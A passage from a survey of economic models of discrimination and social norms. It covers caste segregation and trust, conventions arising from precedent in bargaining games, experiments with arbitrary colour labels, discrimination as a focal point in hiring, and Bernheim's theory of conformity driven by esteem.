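Segregation also depends on how much people need trust. Suppose courts improved enough to make any relationship worth at least 7.7 per period, even without trust between the partners. Accepting the outsider would then bring a total of 77 instead of 70, more than the 76 from refusing, and segregation would break down.

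### Castes with and without a central authority

Choy calls divisions like the one in his model decentralised because each person only has to know which groups her partners have dealt with. He calls a division centralised if it depends on knowing whole chains of past contacts, as in Akerlof's caste code and Pęski and Szentes's market. He doubts that gossip could carry that much information and thinks an institution such as the panchayat, a caste's local assembly in India, has to collect it.

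The distinction is less sharp for Pęski and Szentes than for Akerlof, because social colour already sums up the whole chain. But a community still has to keep the label up to date, which an assembly would do by announcing who is an outcaste.

The two kinds of division also lead to different punishments. In a centralised system, the community can impose severe penalties because it also punishes members who are lenient with offenders (second-order punishment). In Choy's model, nobody punishes leniency, so two partners will cooperate as closely as they safely can, even if one of them has broken the rule. The offender loses some trust but keeps her relationships.

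Choy finds both types among Indian castes. His decentralised example is the Nandiwallas of Maharashtra, whom Robert Hayden described in 1983. A Nandiwalla who breaks the caste rules becomes *eli*, or polluted, without anyone having to announce it. Others won't eat with him and say that they will not give him even fire. But they do give him matches, drink liquor with him and go on visiting him, and he still pitches his tent in the usual place. Until he pays a fine, he is not supposed to do business with other members, take part in most group ceremonies or arrange his children's marriages. A family that honours a marriage agreement with him anyway usually pays only a small amount.

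The Chamars of Uttar Pradesh were much stricter, according to a 1958 study by D. N. Majumdar. In May 1954, a man whose caste assembly had expelled him visited another village without telling anyone of his expulsion. His host gave him a midday meal, as custom required. When the news came out, the host's assembly declared the host an outcaste too, although he had not known he was supposed to shun his guest.

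Both cases show people losing standing with their own caste, and they differ in roughly the way Choy describes. But he chose the two castes to illustrate the distinction, so they cannot show how common either type is. They also don't fit his model exactly, because the fine for honouring a marriage agreement, though small, is still a punishment for failing to punish. Choy suspects that castes begin with decentralised rules and develop central ones as they come to need more cooperation, but he knows of no study that has tested this.

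### Credit between villagers in Nepal

If a small group has to search longer for replacement partners, its members should be able to trust each other more. Choy (2013), in *A Theory of Cooperation through Social Division, with Evidence from Nepal*, tested this prediction on informal loans. A loan without collateral depends on trust, since a villager who doesn't repay can expect no further credit from that lender.

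He used a survey from 1995 and 1996 that covered 2,279 households in 205 wards, local units that typically contain 50 to 500 households in rural areas. For each household, he added up what it owed to friends and relatives and what they owed to it. He then tested whether this total was lower for households whose caste made up a larger share of the ward, after allowing for general differences between castes and between wards.

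A larger caste share went with less credit of this kind. The estimated effect of caste share on the logarithm of credit was −1.953, or −2.012 after he controlled for land, education, household size and other traits. This implies that underlying demand for such credit is about 18 percent lower when a caste's share is ten percentage points higher. About a third of households had any such credit. In a simpler calculation of whether a household had any, the effect was −0.144, so a ten-point increase in caste share went with a fall of about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of having it.

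Credit from banks, shopkeepers, employers and other sources was instead somewhat higher where a caste had a larger share, although the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that members of locally dominant castes needed less credit of every kind.

Choy also compared his explanation with one by Avinash Dixit, in which large groups cooperate less because news of cheating travels less reliably. If Dixit is right, the number of households in a caste should matter, not the caste's share of the ward. When Choy included both measures, the effect of share fell only slightly, to −1.788, while the effect of the number of households shrank to about a sixth of its earlier estimate and was not statistically significant. The result also counts against theories in which people with larger networks are more trustworthy because they have more relationships to lose.

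The evidence is still limited. The survey recorded loans between friends and relatives, and Choy relies on other studies to argue that these are mostly within castes. He reports "quite different" results from later rounds, in 2003–04 and 2010–11, and attributes them to Nepal's civil war. The 2016 version of his paper leaves the test out. Even if the pattern is sound, it supports the link between group size and cooperation more than the claim that people avoid outsiders to protect their reputation. Testing that claim would require observing what happened to villagers who had dealt with a lower caste.

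### Two other ways groups shape trust

Being in a small group is a disadvantage in Harbaugh and To (2014), *Opportunistic discrimination*. A firm deals with one person at a time from either a majority or a minority, and everyone can see whom it has cheated. Suppose that cheating doubles its profit on a deal and that each group stops trusting the firm only when it cheats one of their own. If the majority accounts for three-quarters of its business, the firm treats majority members fairly when its discount factor is at least about 0.57, but minority members only when it is at least 0.8. Between these values, the firm gains by cheating only the minority, because it loses just a quarter of its future business. The majority could prevent this by boycotting the firm too. But if people think the firm might be biased against the minority, majority members have reason to believe it will still treat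 them well, so they keep trading with it. The firm can cheat the minority because it has plenty of other customers, whereas small groups in Choy's model gain trust because their members have few alternatives.

In *Favoritism* (2016), Yann Bramoullé and Sanjeev Goyal explain favouritism as a way of diverting surplus from society at large to one's own group. Suppose an employer splits output equally with whoever she hires. The best person for the job is an outsider who would produce 10, while a friend from her own group would produce 8. If she hires the friend, she loses 1, but her group receives 8 instead of 5. She may accept the loss if she expects other members to do the same for her later. The group gains 3 and the outsider loses 5, so society loses 2. If every group behaves this way and has the same opportunities, they all end up poorer. Like Choy's segregation, this favouritism needs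 mutual favours inside the group, but it does not make anyone more honest.

### Who gains and who loses

By Choy's measure, segregation can benefit everyone. In the example with ten relationship slots, a young person can expect a payoff of 76 per period under segregation and 68 if everyone deals with everyone, because better cooperation in nine existing relationships outweighs the longer search for a tenth. With two slots the systems are equally good, and with one, segregation is worse.

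Potoms and Truyts study symbols that people can choose, such as a flag or a style of dress. They find that people with a rarer symbol can cooperate more closely because they would have to search longer for a new partner. They cite research on Jewish peddlers in the nineteenth century, who were trusted as middlemen in high-stakes financial dealings partly because they belonged to a despised minority and the hostility around them left them few other options.

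Choy's equal payoffs also depend on assuming that the groups have the same resources. He discusses two studies of Indian communities where resources differed. In Tirupur, a textile town, one group had more capital and another was better at running firms, yet the capital stayed with the first group, where it earned less. Elsewhere in India, low-caste farmers had poorer harvests in villages where higher castes owned most of the land, because they could not buy irrigation water from the higher-caste landowners. Refusing to trade hurts a group that owns the water far less than a group that needs it.

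Some of the harm from segregation falls within the favoured group. In Choy's 2013 model, education makes meeting a wide variety of people more valuable. Someone with enough education can no longer convince her group that she will stay away from outsiders, so her partners trust her less. She may therefore avoid schooling that would otherwise have been worthwhile.

*Search, Dating, and Segregation in Marriage* (2023) finds a similar tension even when no one fears sanctions. It models people who spend time learning about a possible partner before deciding whether to marry. If one equilibrium is better for everyone than another, it must also be more segregated. A policy that reduced segregation in that market would therefore leave at least some people worse off.

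These results do not make the treatment fair. In the example with groups of 40, 40 and 20 percent, segregation raises the average value of a new partnership from 16.2 to about 16.8, but it lowers the value for the smallest group to 14.3. Members of that group are as good partners as anyone else and cannot change their colour. They lose from an arrangement that mainly benefits others, and nothing in the model compensates them. Even where the payoffs are equal, as in Choy's example, one group is still refused by people who know that its members are no worse than themselves.

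Onuchic notes that critics sometimes accuse economics of "justifying discriminatory behavior" by presenting it as efficient. She answers that only some of the theories have this implication. Eeckhout and Choy find that segregation does better than particular alternatives, namely a market in which everyone wastes the first two periods and one in which partners are too easy to replace. In Eeckhout's market, a lottery would do as well as segregation without disadvantaging any group. In Choy's, a deposit that cheaters forfeit could make cheating costly without anyone having to refuse an outsider, though somebody would have to hold the deposits and decide who had cheated.

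## Young's account: discrimination as a convention that grows from precedent

In Peyton Young's theory, people follow a rule because it lets them predict what the next person they meet will do, and anyone who ignores it fails to coordinate with that person. This requires no reaction from third parties, unlike Choy's model, in which a woman who deals with an outsider loses some of her own partners' trust.

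Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, calls such a rule a convention. Driving on the left and using a particular railway gauge are examples. Until the late twentieth century, New South Wales and Victoria had different gauges, and trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

A convention can also settle who gets more. If members of one group have usually asked for the larger share of a deal, and members of another have usually let them have it, a newcomer from either group does best by doing what their own group has done.

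### Learning from a few precedents

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, asks how people who know little about their society and reason only a little could arrive at a convention. Different people play the same game over and over. Before each play, a person finds out what others did in a few recent plays drawn at random. She assumes her partner will behave like the people in this sample, and she chooses the best reply. Occasionally she makes a mistake or tries something new.

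*Coalitional stochastic stability* restates Young's result for the case where nobody makes mistakes. If the sample of precedents is small enough compared with the memory it comes from, play in a wide class of games settles on an equilibrium that people have followed "for as long as anybody can remember". Small samples help because several people in a row may happen to hear about the same few precedents and respond in the same way. Their choices then become precedents, and eventually every sample points to the same behaviour.

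The people in this model never plan ahead. Young defends this assumption by arguing that one person can rarely change the course of events within a reasonable time when the population is large and meetings are random. He makes an exception for villages and other close-knit groups, where a prominent person may be able to set an example.

### Counting mistakes

Enough mistakes together can end a convention. For example, traders might choose between gold and silver. Two traders get 3 each if both use gold, 2 each if both use silver, and nothing if they don't match. Each trader samples five past plays.

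If gold is the convention, a trader switches to silver only when at least three of her five precedents are silver, because with three the expected payoff from silver (2 × 3/5) equals that from gold (3 × 2/5). If silver is the convention, two gold precedents are enough to make her switch to gold. Suppose each trader makes a given mistake one time in 100. The chance of three mistakes together is then roughly one in a million, and the chance of two is roughly one in 10,000, so the traders abandon silver about 100 times as readily as gold. If mistakes happen one time in 1,000, the ratio rises to about 1,000.

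A convention is stochastically stable if people follow it almost all the time in the long run when mistakes are very rare. Here gold is stochastically stable and silver is not. A change of convention also depends on which plays people happen to hear about, but the chance of hearing about the right ones doesn't shrink as mistakes become rarer, so only the mistakes matter.

The stable convention need not be the best one. Suppose a trader who offers gold to a silver user now loses 2, while the silver user still gets nothing. Traders leave gold when 3/7 of their precedents are silver, but they leave silver only when 4/7 are gold. Silver is then stochastically stable, although everyone would be better off with gold. In games with two players and two actions, *The Evolution of Conventions* shows that the stable equilibrium is essentially the one economists call risk-dominant, meaning the safer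 choice for someone unsure what her partner will do. When there are more than two conventions, Young finds the route from each convention to every other that takes the fewest mistakes. The stable convention is the one that people can reach from all the others with the fewest mistakes in total.

### Dividing a pie between two groups

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000; published as a book chapter in 2001) apply this theory to discrimination in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. In their model, two people meet and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. If the demands add up to no more than 100 percent, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The table shows what one person gets.

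| Your demand | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone also carries a visible tag, dark or light, which has no bearing on their skill or their claim to the pie. Each person remembers what recent dark and light partners demanded and chooses a best reply to each colour separately.

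Three conventions are then possible between the groups. Dark and light people may split the pie equally, dark people may get 70 and light people 30, or the reverse. Under the convention that favours dark people, a light person who demands half gets nothing instead of 30, because his partner demands 70. A dark person who demands only half gets 50 instead of 70. Either one loses by departing from the convention, even if nobody else hears of it.

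Arrow's objection is weak here, because a dark person who treats light people equally earns less. People also do not need to know a partner's record, because they base their expectations on colour alone.

To find out which convention lasts, we can work out how many mistakes each would survive. Suppose the equal split is customary and a fraction *p* of a light person's dark partners have mistakenly demanded 70. Asking for half now brings him 50(1 − *p*) on average, while asking for 30 brings a certain 30. He gives in when

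50(1 − *p*) ≤ 30, or *p* ≥ 2/5.

Now suppose the custom gives dark people 70, and a fraction *p* of a dark person's light partners have mistakenly demanded half. Demanding 70 brings her 70(1 − *p*), while demanding 50 brings a certain 50. She lowers her demand when

70(1 − *p*) ≤ 50, or *p* ≥ 2/7.

Other mistakes could also end each convention, but they would have to be more common.

| Convention | Mistake | Response | Share of remembered plays needed |
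|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal split** | One group demands 70 | The other asks for 30 | 2/5 |
| **Equal split** | One group asks for 30 | The other demands 70 | 5/7 |
| **Dark 70, light 30** | Light people demand 50 | Dark people ask for 50 | 2/7 |
| **Dark 70, light 30** | Dark people ask for 30 | Light people demand 70 | 3/7 |
| **Dark 70, light 30** | Light people demand 70 | Dark people ask for 30 | 4/7 |
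| **Dark 70, light 30** | Dark people ask for 50 | Light people demand 50 | 3/5 |

If people remember 35 plays, leaving the equal split takes 14 mistakes and leaving an unequal one takes 10. Reaching equality from the two unequal conventions therefore takes 10 + 10 = 20 mistakes in total, while reaching the convention that favours dark people from the other two takes 14 + 10 = 24. Equality has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable. Axtell and colleagues state more generally that equality prevails in the long run, both between and within the groups, when memories are long and the population is large compared with the length of memory.

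The arithmetic also shows that the favoured group gives way more easily, because a dark person who demands 70 instead of 50 risks a sure 50 for an extra 20. Once enough light people have refused to accept 30, she prefers to demand 50.

The method treats these refusals as independent mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that this can give unrealistic results where people can act together. For example, ten light people could agree to demand half, instead of each doing so by mistake.

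### How long the long run is

Axtell and colleagues simulated the game on a computer to see what happens before it reaches its long-run state. They first simulated people without tags. In one run, 100 people each remembered ten plays and had a 20 percent chance of choosing at random. After 80 periods, nearly everyone was demanding half.

Another run produced a "fractious" state, in which some people demanded 70, others demanded 30, and nobody learned to ask for half. People who had never met a partner who asked for half had no reason to try it, since 70 or 30 always does better against a mixture of high and low demands. Because many demands clashed and others left part of the pie unclaimed, people got only about a quarter of a pie each, roughly half of what equal division would have given them. The state lasted for more than a billion periods.

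There were no classes in that society, because the same person would demand 70 at one time and 30 at another. Classes appeared once people had tags. In these simulations there were 50 dark and 50 light people, with memories of 20 plays and the same 20 percent chance of a random choice. The rules never changed, but different random starting points led to different societies:

- After 150 periods, one society had come close to equal division both between and within the groups.
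- In another, also after 150 periods, dark and light people shared equally with each other, and so did dark people among themselves, but light people were still quarrelling with other light people.
- After 225 periods, a third society had equal division within each group, while dark people took 70 from light people and left them 30.
- After 260 periods, a fourth had dark people dominating light people and sharing equally among themselves, while light people quarrelled with each other.

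The last society interested them most because the people at the bottom lose twice. Everyone in it chooses the best reply to their own experience.

They then measured how long a society takes to get from a bad state to equal division. This time grows exponentially with memory length and population size. In a society of ten people without tags and with a 10 percent chance of choosing at random, quarrelling lasted more than 100,000 periods on average when people remembered 13 plays, and around a million when they remembered 18. People bargain about once per period, so if a period were a day, these waits would be more than 270 years and about 2,700 years.

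Those figures are for how long quarrelling lasts in a society without groups. In a small society of that kind, it could end after something like a thousand periods. Class divisions lasted longer. Even with only ten people of each colour, memories of ten plays and a 10 percent chance of random choice, a society in the fourth state above escaped so rarely that Axtell and colleagues could not study its escapes systematically. They left the expected life of a class system as an open problem.

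Equality's long-run advantage may therefore mean little to people living under an unequal convention. The length of the wait, however, depends on the assumption that anyone can meet anyone. If people deal mostly with neighbours, a few of them can change their local custom, and the wait depends much less on the size of the whole population.

Unequal treatment can also emerge when people learn in other ways. In *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination in spatial prisoner's dilemma model* (2017), people copy successful neighbours instead of working out a best reply. When they strongly tend to copy the most successful neighbour, discriminating strategies take over, and people with one arbitrary label end up earning more than people with the other. Unlike the convention that divides a pie 70–30, this hierarchy reduces cooperation overall.

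### Red and blue players

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tested whether real people would build a convention on a meaningless label. Their 640 participants, mostly students at the University of Sydney, played the hawk-dove game, in which each player chooses to bargain hard (hawk) or softly (dove). There were 32 sessions, each with 16 to 26 players.

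| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2, −2 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In theory, players who cannot tell each other apart will choose hawk a third of the time, because at that rate hawk and dove have the same average payoff. But if players can see each other's colours and blue players happen to choose hawk less than a third of the time, red players do better by choosing hawk against them. Blue players then do better by choosing dove against red players, and a small accidental difference grows into a rule.

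In 24 of the sessions, each player drew a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone. The computer then told players each opponent's colour, but nothing else about that person. Opponents changed every round. After each round, the screen showed how red and blue players had behaved and each colour's average earnings.

In 16 of these sessions, the players began with 32 rounds of hawk-dove. A convention that favoured one colour formed in 15 of them, on average by about the sixteenth round. Blue was favoured in nine sessions and red in six, a split consistent with chance. Over all 32 rounds in those 15 sessions, players of the favoured colour chose hawk in 62 percent of their meetings with the other colour, and the others chose it in 26 percent. The favoured players earned an average of 36.8 cents a round and the others 20.7.

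Players could punish someone for breaking the convention only by what they did in that one meeting. The experiment therefore supports Young's claim that unequal treatment can arise and persist without sanctions. But the on-screen reports of each colour's behaviour after every round helped the convention develop. Outside a laboratory, people would have to learn how each group behaves from their own experience or from hearsay.

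The players then played 32 rounds of an amended game with a third option. If both players chose it, each got 3, but a player who chose it against a hawk lost 1 while the hawk got 4. Standard theory predicts that this cooperative option will disappear, because hawk is the best reply to it.

In the last 11 rounds of the sessions where a convention had formed, two players of the disadvantaged colour both cooperated in 90 percent of their meetings. Two players of the favoured colour both cooperated in only 4 percent of theirs, and both chose hawk in about half. The convention held between colours, with one player choosing hawk and the other dove in 81 percent of meetings. Cooperation among the disadvantaged players nearly closed the gap in earnings, leaving them with 70.5 cents a round against 77 for the favoured players.

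This is the reverse of the society that most interested Axtell and his colleagues, in which the dominant group was united and the lower one divided. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the favoured players learned from the earlier game to feel entitled to more, so only the disadvantaged players saw equal cooperation as fair. They add that the disadvantaged players may also have come to see themselves as a group. Habit alone is a poor explanation, because disadvantaged players almost never cooperated with a favoured player they expected to be uncooperative (2 times out of 722).

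The order of the games mattered too. In the other eight colour sessions, the players started with the amended game, and a discriminatory convention formed in only one session. When these players moved on to ordinary hawk-dove, one formed in four sessions. An early chance to cooperate apparently made people less likely to use colour, which a theory based only on best replies does not explain.

### Choosing the worker whom others will choose

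Basu (2017), in *Discrimination as Focal Point*, applies the idea to hiring. He supposes that a worker does one job better if someone else has also given him work. In his example, one person needs a gardener and another wants to lend money. A gardener with a loan can buy seed and fertiliser more easily, and a borrower with a gardening contract is more likely to repay.

Suppose each of the two employers gets 2 if they choose the same worker and 1 if they choose different workers. There are two white and two black workers, all equally able. An employer can pick at random from all four, only from the white workers, or only from the black ones. If both pick from all four, they choose the same person a quarter of the time and average 1.25 each. If both pick only white workers, they choose the same person half the time and average 1.5. An employer who then switched to black workers would get 1,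 and one who ignored colour would average 1.25.

Discrimination in favour of either colour is therefore an equilibrium, and so is colour-blind hiring. Basu argues that race, caste or gender becomes the focal point that lets employers coordinate. When other employers favour white workers, a white worker is more productive for an employer than an equally skilled black worker. Basu uses this to question a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers invented job applications and found that those with typically white names got more replies. He suggests that the employers may have had no racial bias of their own and may only have expected customers and colleagues to prefer the white applicant.

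Under Young's method, equality is the most durable outcome when people bargain over shares of a pie, but the least durable in Basu's market. If an employer there remembers only colour-blind hiring, all three ways of choosing look equally good to her, since each brings 1.25. She may then start to favour one colour without making a mistake, and others who hear of it have a reason to do the same. Once discrimination is established, half of the remembered choices would have to favour the other colour before anyone wanted to change.

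Colour is useful to employers in this market only because they have no better way to coordinate. If they could tell each other a single name, they would always choose the same worker and get 2 each, which is more than they get by discriminating.

### When one group is smaller

In Basu's model, discrimination works best in favour of a small group, because two employers choosing from a short list are more likely to choose the same person. If two of ten workers are white and eight are black, favouring the white workers gives each employer a payoff of 1.5, compared with 1.125 for favouring the black workers. Basu thinks this may be one reason it is hard to raise the standing of women, who make up half the population.

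The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have studied how a minority can end up with less in bargaining simply because its members meet the majority more often than the reverse. Suppose 90 dark and 10 light people meet at random in the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70. About 91 percent of a light person's encounters are with dark people, so he will have met 20 of them after about 22 encounters, whereas a dark person needs nearly 200 encounters to meet 20 light people.

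Now suppose that at first half of all demands are for 70 and the rest are equally divided between 50 and 30. The best reply is then to ask for 30. Light people soon learn this and begin asking dark people for 30, while most dark people still have hardly any experience of light people. By the time dark people have learned what to expect, light people are asking for little, so dark people's best reply is to demand 70. O'Connor called this the cultural Red King effect.

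The effect can also favor the minority. If four-fifths of early demands were for 30 and the rest for 50, the best reply would be to demand 70, and the minority would learn this first. A minority's outcome in such a model therefore depends on whether cautious or bold demands do better at the beginning.

Group size matters in another way if people respond to what the whole other group is doing rather than to a fixed number of remembered plays. Suppose that 20 dark people face 80 light people, and that people depart from a convention only to try to get more. A convention that favours the dark minority ends only if at least 2/7 of the light people, or 23, demand half at the same time. Equality gives way to that convention if only 2/5 of the dark people, or eight, demand 70 at the same time. An unequal convention that benefits a small elite is then stochastically stable, and equality is not.

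### Conventions that people police

People often punish those who break real discriminatory norms, as they did in the Indian caste system and the American South. In the bargaining model, however, a dark person who offers a light person an equal share hurts only herself, so her neighbours have no reason to object.

Young does not claim that conventions exclude punishment. In his view, what matters for the way norms change is that each person's behaviour reinforces everyone else's, whether or not fear of punishment is the reason. But adding a sanction can change which convention lasts. Suppose that while the 70–30 split is customary, other dark people impose a cost of *f* on any dark person who asks a light person for only half. She now lowers her demand when

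70(1 − *p*) ≤ 50 − *f*, or *p* ≥ (20 + *f*)/70.

When *f* is 8, the threshold is 2/5, the same as the threshold for leaving equality. If the sanction is any larger and no similar sanction protects the equal split, the unequal convention becomes the stochastically stable one. A penalty worth less than a tenth of the pie is enough to cancel equality's long-run advantage. Violence against light people who demand half would have a similar effect, because it would make those demands rarer.

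This calculation assumes that the sanction exists. Abramczuk (2016), in *Evolutionary Stability of Discriminating Social Norms*, includes the sanction in an evolutionary model, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. Two people can each do a basic task, such as food production, or a complementary task, such as education, which is useful only if the other person does the basic one. If they divide the work, the person doing the complementary task gets 6 and the other gets 4. If both do the basic task, each gets 2. Each person also has one of two permanent labels, which have no effect on ability.

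Labels alone cannot keep the division of work stable. Suppose people with different labels take turns at the better task, and anyone whose partner breaks the pattern refuses to work with that partner again. Then a few people arrive who take turns in the opposite order, along with a few who forgive one mix-up. The forgiving people sort out the confusion with those who reverse the order and work with them from then on. The original players refuse to do so and gain nothing from those meetings. Because forgiving people gain more, others can abandon the original rule.

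Third-party sanctions solve this problem. Everyone starts out as a friend, and friends follow the rule with each other. Anyone who breaks the rule, or who forgives a rule-breaker by cooperating with them, becomes a foe, and everybody refuses to work with foes. This is second-order punishment again, and Abramczuk proves that it can stabilise a division of work based on labels.

It can stabilise a fair division or an unfair one. Under the fair rule, people with different labels take turns at the better task. Under the unfair rule, people with one label always get it. If the labels are equally common and everyone follows the rule, each person averages 3.5 under the fair rule, while the unfair rule gives 4 to the privileged and 3 to the others. Abramczuk finds that the fair rule is safe from any combination of rival strategies if at least 80 percent of the population follows it, while the unfair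 rule needs about 82 percent.

As in the bargaining model, equality has an advantage, but it is only two percentage points and can disappear when the groups differ in size. If 30 percent of people have one label, the rule that needs the fewest followers gives them only about 42 percent of the joint payoff when they work with the majority. Members of the minority can accept less from each meeting with the majority because they have more of these meetings.

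The model adds the policing that conventions are said to leave out, but this brings back the requirements of Kandori's theory. Everyone must know what everyone else has done, or at least who currently counts as a foe. The disadvantaged must also help punish people who break the rule, including members of their own group who try to take the better task. Abramczuk does not settle how much the unfair rule would weaken if the disadvantaged stopped punishing people.

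## Bernheim's account: conforming to be well thought of

The penalty in Douglas Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) is other people's low opinion, which takes less organising than Abramczuk's sanctions. The people in his model have different preferences and cannot see each other's, so they infer them from actions and judge each other accordingly. Everyone takes this into account before acting.

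### A simplified example

Suppose the shops in a town customarily close one day a week. Each shopkeeper has a private ideal, *t*, for the number of days to close. Conforming to the norm costs her (1 − *t*)², so the cost rises steeply with the distance between the norm and her ideal. If she departs from the norm she does exactly as she likes, but her neighbours think less of her, which is as bad for her as losing *w*. She conforms if

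(1 − *t*)² ≤ *w*.

With *w* = 0.25, everyone with an ideal between 0.5 and 1.5 days conforms. A shopkeeper whose ideal is 0.6 gives up 0.16 to avoid losing 0.25. One whose ideal is 0 would have to give up 1, so she stays open all week and accepts the disapproval.

Economists call this pooling. People of different private types choose the same action, so the action does not reveal their types. A visitor who saw the closed shops could not tell which owners wanted to close.

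This example simplifies Bernheim's model by assuming that any departure from the norm, however small, brings the same fixed penalty. Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, object that such an assumption builds conformity into a model without explaining it. But if disapproval simply grows with the size of the departure, a model can explain only norms that match what people most admire, not norms that most people would rather change. Bernheim's full model avoids both problems because the sudden loss of esteem for departing from the norm follows from the conclusions people draw about each other.

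### Where the loss of esteem comes from

In the full model, a person of type *t* who takes action *x* receives

*U* = *g*(*x* − *t*) + λ × (expected esteem, given *x*).

The first term is her intrinsic utility, which is highest when she does what she privately prefers and falls faster and faster as she moves away from that. The second term is the esteem she expects, multiplied by λ, the weight she puts on esteem. Esteem depends on what others believe her type to be, so her action affects it only as evidence of her type.

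Patel and Cartwright work through a special case. Workers choose a working day of 0 to 20 hours, and their private ideals are spread evenly over the same range. People most admire a worker whose ideal is ten hours. They consider someone with a lower ideal lazy, and someone with a higher one neglectful of his family. A worker's loss is the square of the gap between his hours and his ideal, plus λ times the square of the gap between ten and the ideal others attribute to him.

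If λ is small, people can tell from someone's hours how much he would like to work, even though nearly everyone moves some way towards ten. At λ = 0.25, someone who would like to work 5 hours works about 6.5. Others know how much people adjust, so they correctly infer that he would like to work 5. If he worked only 5 hours, they would think he wanted to work about 3.

The condition for pooling comes from asking how far this adjustment can go. Close to the admired ideal, suppose that a worker who would like to fall short of ten hours by *s* actually falls short by a fraction *k* of that amount. He is then working (1 − *k*)*s* longer than he likes, so a little extra work costs him 2(1 − *k*)*s* per hour. It also makes his ideal appear closer to ten by 1/*k* hours for each hour worked, which is worth 2λ*s*/*k*. The two balance when

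*k*(1 − *k*) = λ.

The left side is never more than 1/4, so if λ is greater than that, no fraction works, and people near the ideal can no longer show exactly who they are. Those with slightly low ideals work more to set themselves apart from lazier workers, while those with slightly high ideals work less to set themselves apart from people with even higher ideals. There aren't enough distinct choices near ten hours to separate them all, so they all work ten hours.

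At λ = 0.5, everyone with an ideal between about 7 and 13 hours works exactly ten. Everyone else works at most about 9.4 hours or at least about 10.6. Consider a worker whose ideal is 8. If she leaves six minutes early, others conclude that her ideal is just under 7, because people with that ideal are the most ready to break the norm. She gains 0.39 in intrinsic utility but loses 3.2 in esteem. Working the 8 hours she prefers would be worse still, because others would conclude that her ideal is about 5.

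Extreme types still depart from the norm because they would lose more by conforming than they lose in esteem by departing. A worker who would rather not work at all would lose 100 by working ten hours but only 50 in esteem by staying at home. Since people already think as badly of him as they can, he has no reason to compromise.

Bernheim's general result has the same form. Hallman and Spiro (2022), in *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, restate it in a simpler setting. Everyone reveals their type when the weight on esteem is below a threshold λ\*, and those nearest the norm pool when it is above. They also show that this result depends on the shape of the intrinsic cost. If the first small pretence is the hardest and further pretence adds little to that cost, then once esteem matters enough, some of the most despised people imitate the most admired ones completely, while those in between do not. Hallman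 and Spiro call this hypocrisy, as distinct from conformity.

### Customs and fads

More people follow the norm when they care more about esteem. In the working-hours example, the share of workers who conform to a ten-hour norm rises quickly once λ passes the threshold.

| Weight on esteem (λ) | Share who work exactly ten hours |
|---|---|
| **0.3** | Less than 1% |
| **0.5** | 31% |
| **1** | 81% |
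| **1.5** | 100% |

It also widens the range of possible norms. At λ = 1.5, any norm from 8 to 12 hours can hold. Everyone whose ideal is at least 4 hours will follow a 12-hour norm, although the average worker wants to work 10 hours and people most admire those who want to work 10. Above λ = 6, even a 20-hour norm is possible.

Bernheim used the model to distinguish customs from fads. A custom forms when esteem matters a great deal to people. Most of them follow it, and it can survive changes in what they privately prefer. A fad forms when esteem matters only a little more than it must for a norm to form at all. Only a small group follows it, and a shift in tastes can easily end it. Patel and Cartwright acknowledge that the model cannot predict which of the possible norms a community will have, but they point out that many real norms, such as clapping to show appreciation, look just as arbitrary.

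### Applying the model to discrimination

Using Bernheim's general model of conformity to explain discrimination is an extension of his work. He did not apply it to discrimination, and Onuchic mentions it only as another way to model social norms.

In the shopkeeper example, the scale can measure how she treats customers from another group. At 0 she serves them like anyone else, at 1 she serves them after everyone from her own group, and at 2 she turns them away. The norm is 1, and neighbours take a shopkeeper's conduct as a sign of how loyal she is to the group. If *w* is 0.25, a shopkeeper whose ideal is 0.6 makes outsiders wait, though she would prefer to treat them more equally. If *w* is 1, even a shopkeeper whose ideal is 0, equal treatment, makes them wait. The norm also restrains a shopkeeper whose ideal is 1.5, who would like to treat outsiders worse but only serves them last.

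In Bernheim's model, the sanction is only a lower opinion. Nobody has to boycott the shop, and a neighbour gives up nothing by thinking less of its owner. The model therefore avoids McAdams's objection that Akerlof left the boycotters' motive unexplained. It also needs no second-order punishment, because people draw conclusions from what they see without being threatened.

But for the extension to work, neighbours must admire a certain degree of loyalty to their own group and be unsure how loyal each shopkeeper is, though they need not dislike outsiders. If everyone were known to favour equal treatment, neighbours would learn nothing about a shopkeeper who served an outsider promptly, and the shopkeeper would lose no esteem. Pęski and Szentes's model requires neither condition, since people in it can discriminate even when they are all alike and known to be so.

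Arrow's objection also applies here, because a shopkeeper who gives up sales to keep her neighbours' respect earns less than a newcomer who doesn't care what they think. The objection is weaker only if esteem is worth money. Bernheim assumed that people desire esteem and defended this on evolutionary grounds, arguing that well-regarded people may have more chances to reproduce. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) points out that this argument would fit equally well if people had no taste for esteem but correctly expected approval to bring material benefits. A bad opinion would then matter because it led to worse treatment later, and the sanction would be closer to the withdrawal of business in Kandori's theory.

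The legal scholar Eric Posner gave a similar signalling account of discrimination. In his theory, the hidden trait is a person's discount factor. Someone who gives up a profit today to follow a norm shows that she values the future, which makes her a more reliable partner. Her neighbours then have a business reason to prefer her, even if they don't care about the norm.

### When people misjudge one another

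Everyone in Bernheim's model draws correct conclusions on average. But once people pool, meaning that they act alike despite wanting different things, others can learn little from their behaviour about what they want. People can therefore easily be wrong about each other after opinions change.

Suppose every shopkeeper in the town used to think it right to serve outsiders last, but each now has a private ideal of 0.6. Conforming makes each of them worse off by 0.16. Suppose also that the esteem a shopkeeper expects to lose by breaking the norm is 0.3 times the share of neighbours she believes still support it. She conforms if she thinks that share is at least 54 percent. If each believes that 80 percent of the others support the norm, she expects to lose 0.24, so she keeps serving outsiders last. The others see this and take it as further evidence of support. The norm persists although nobody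 supports it any more, and it would end if they all learned this.

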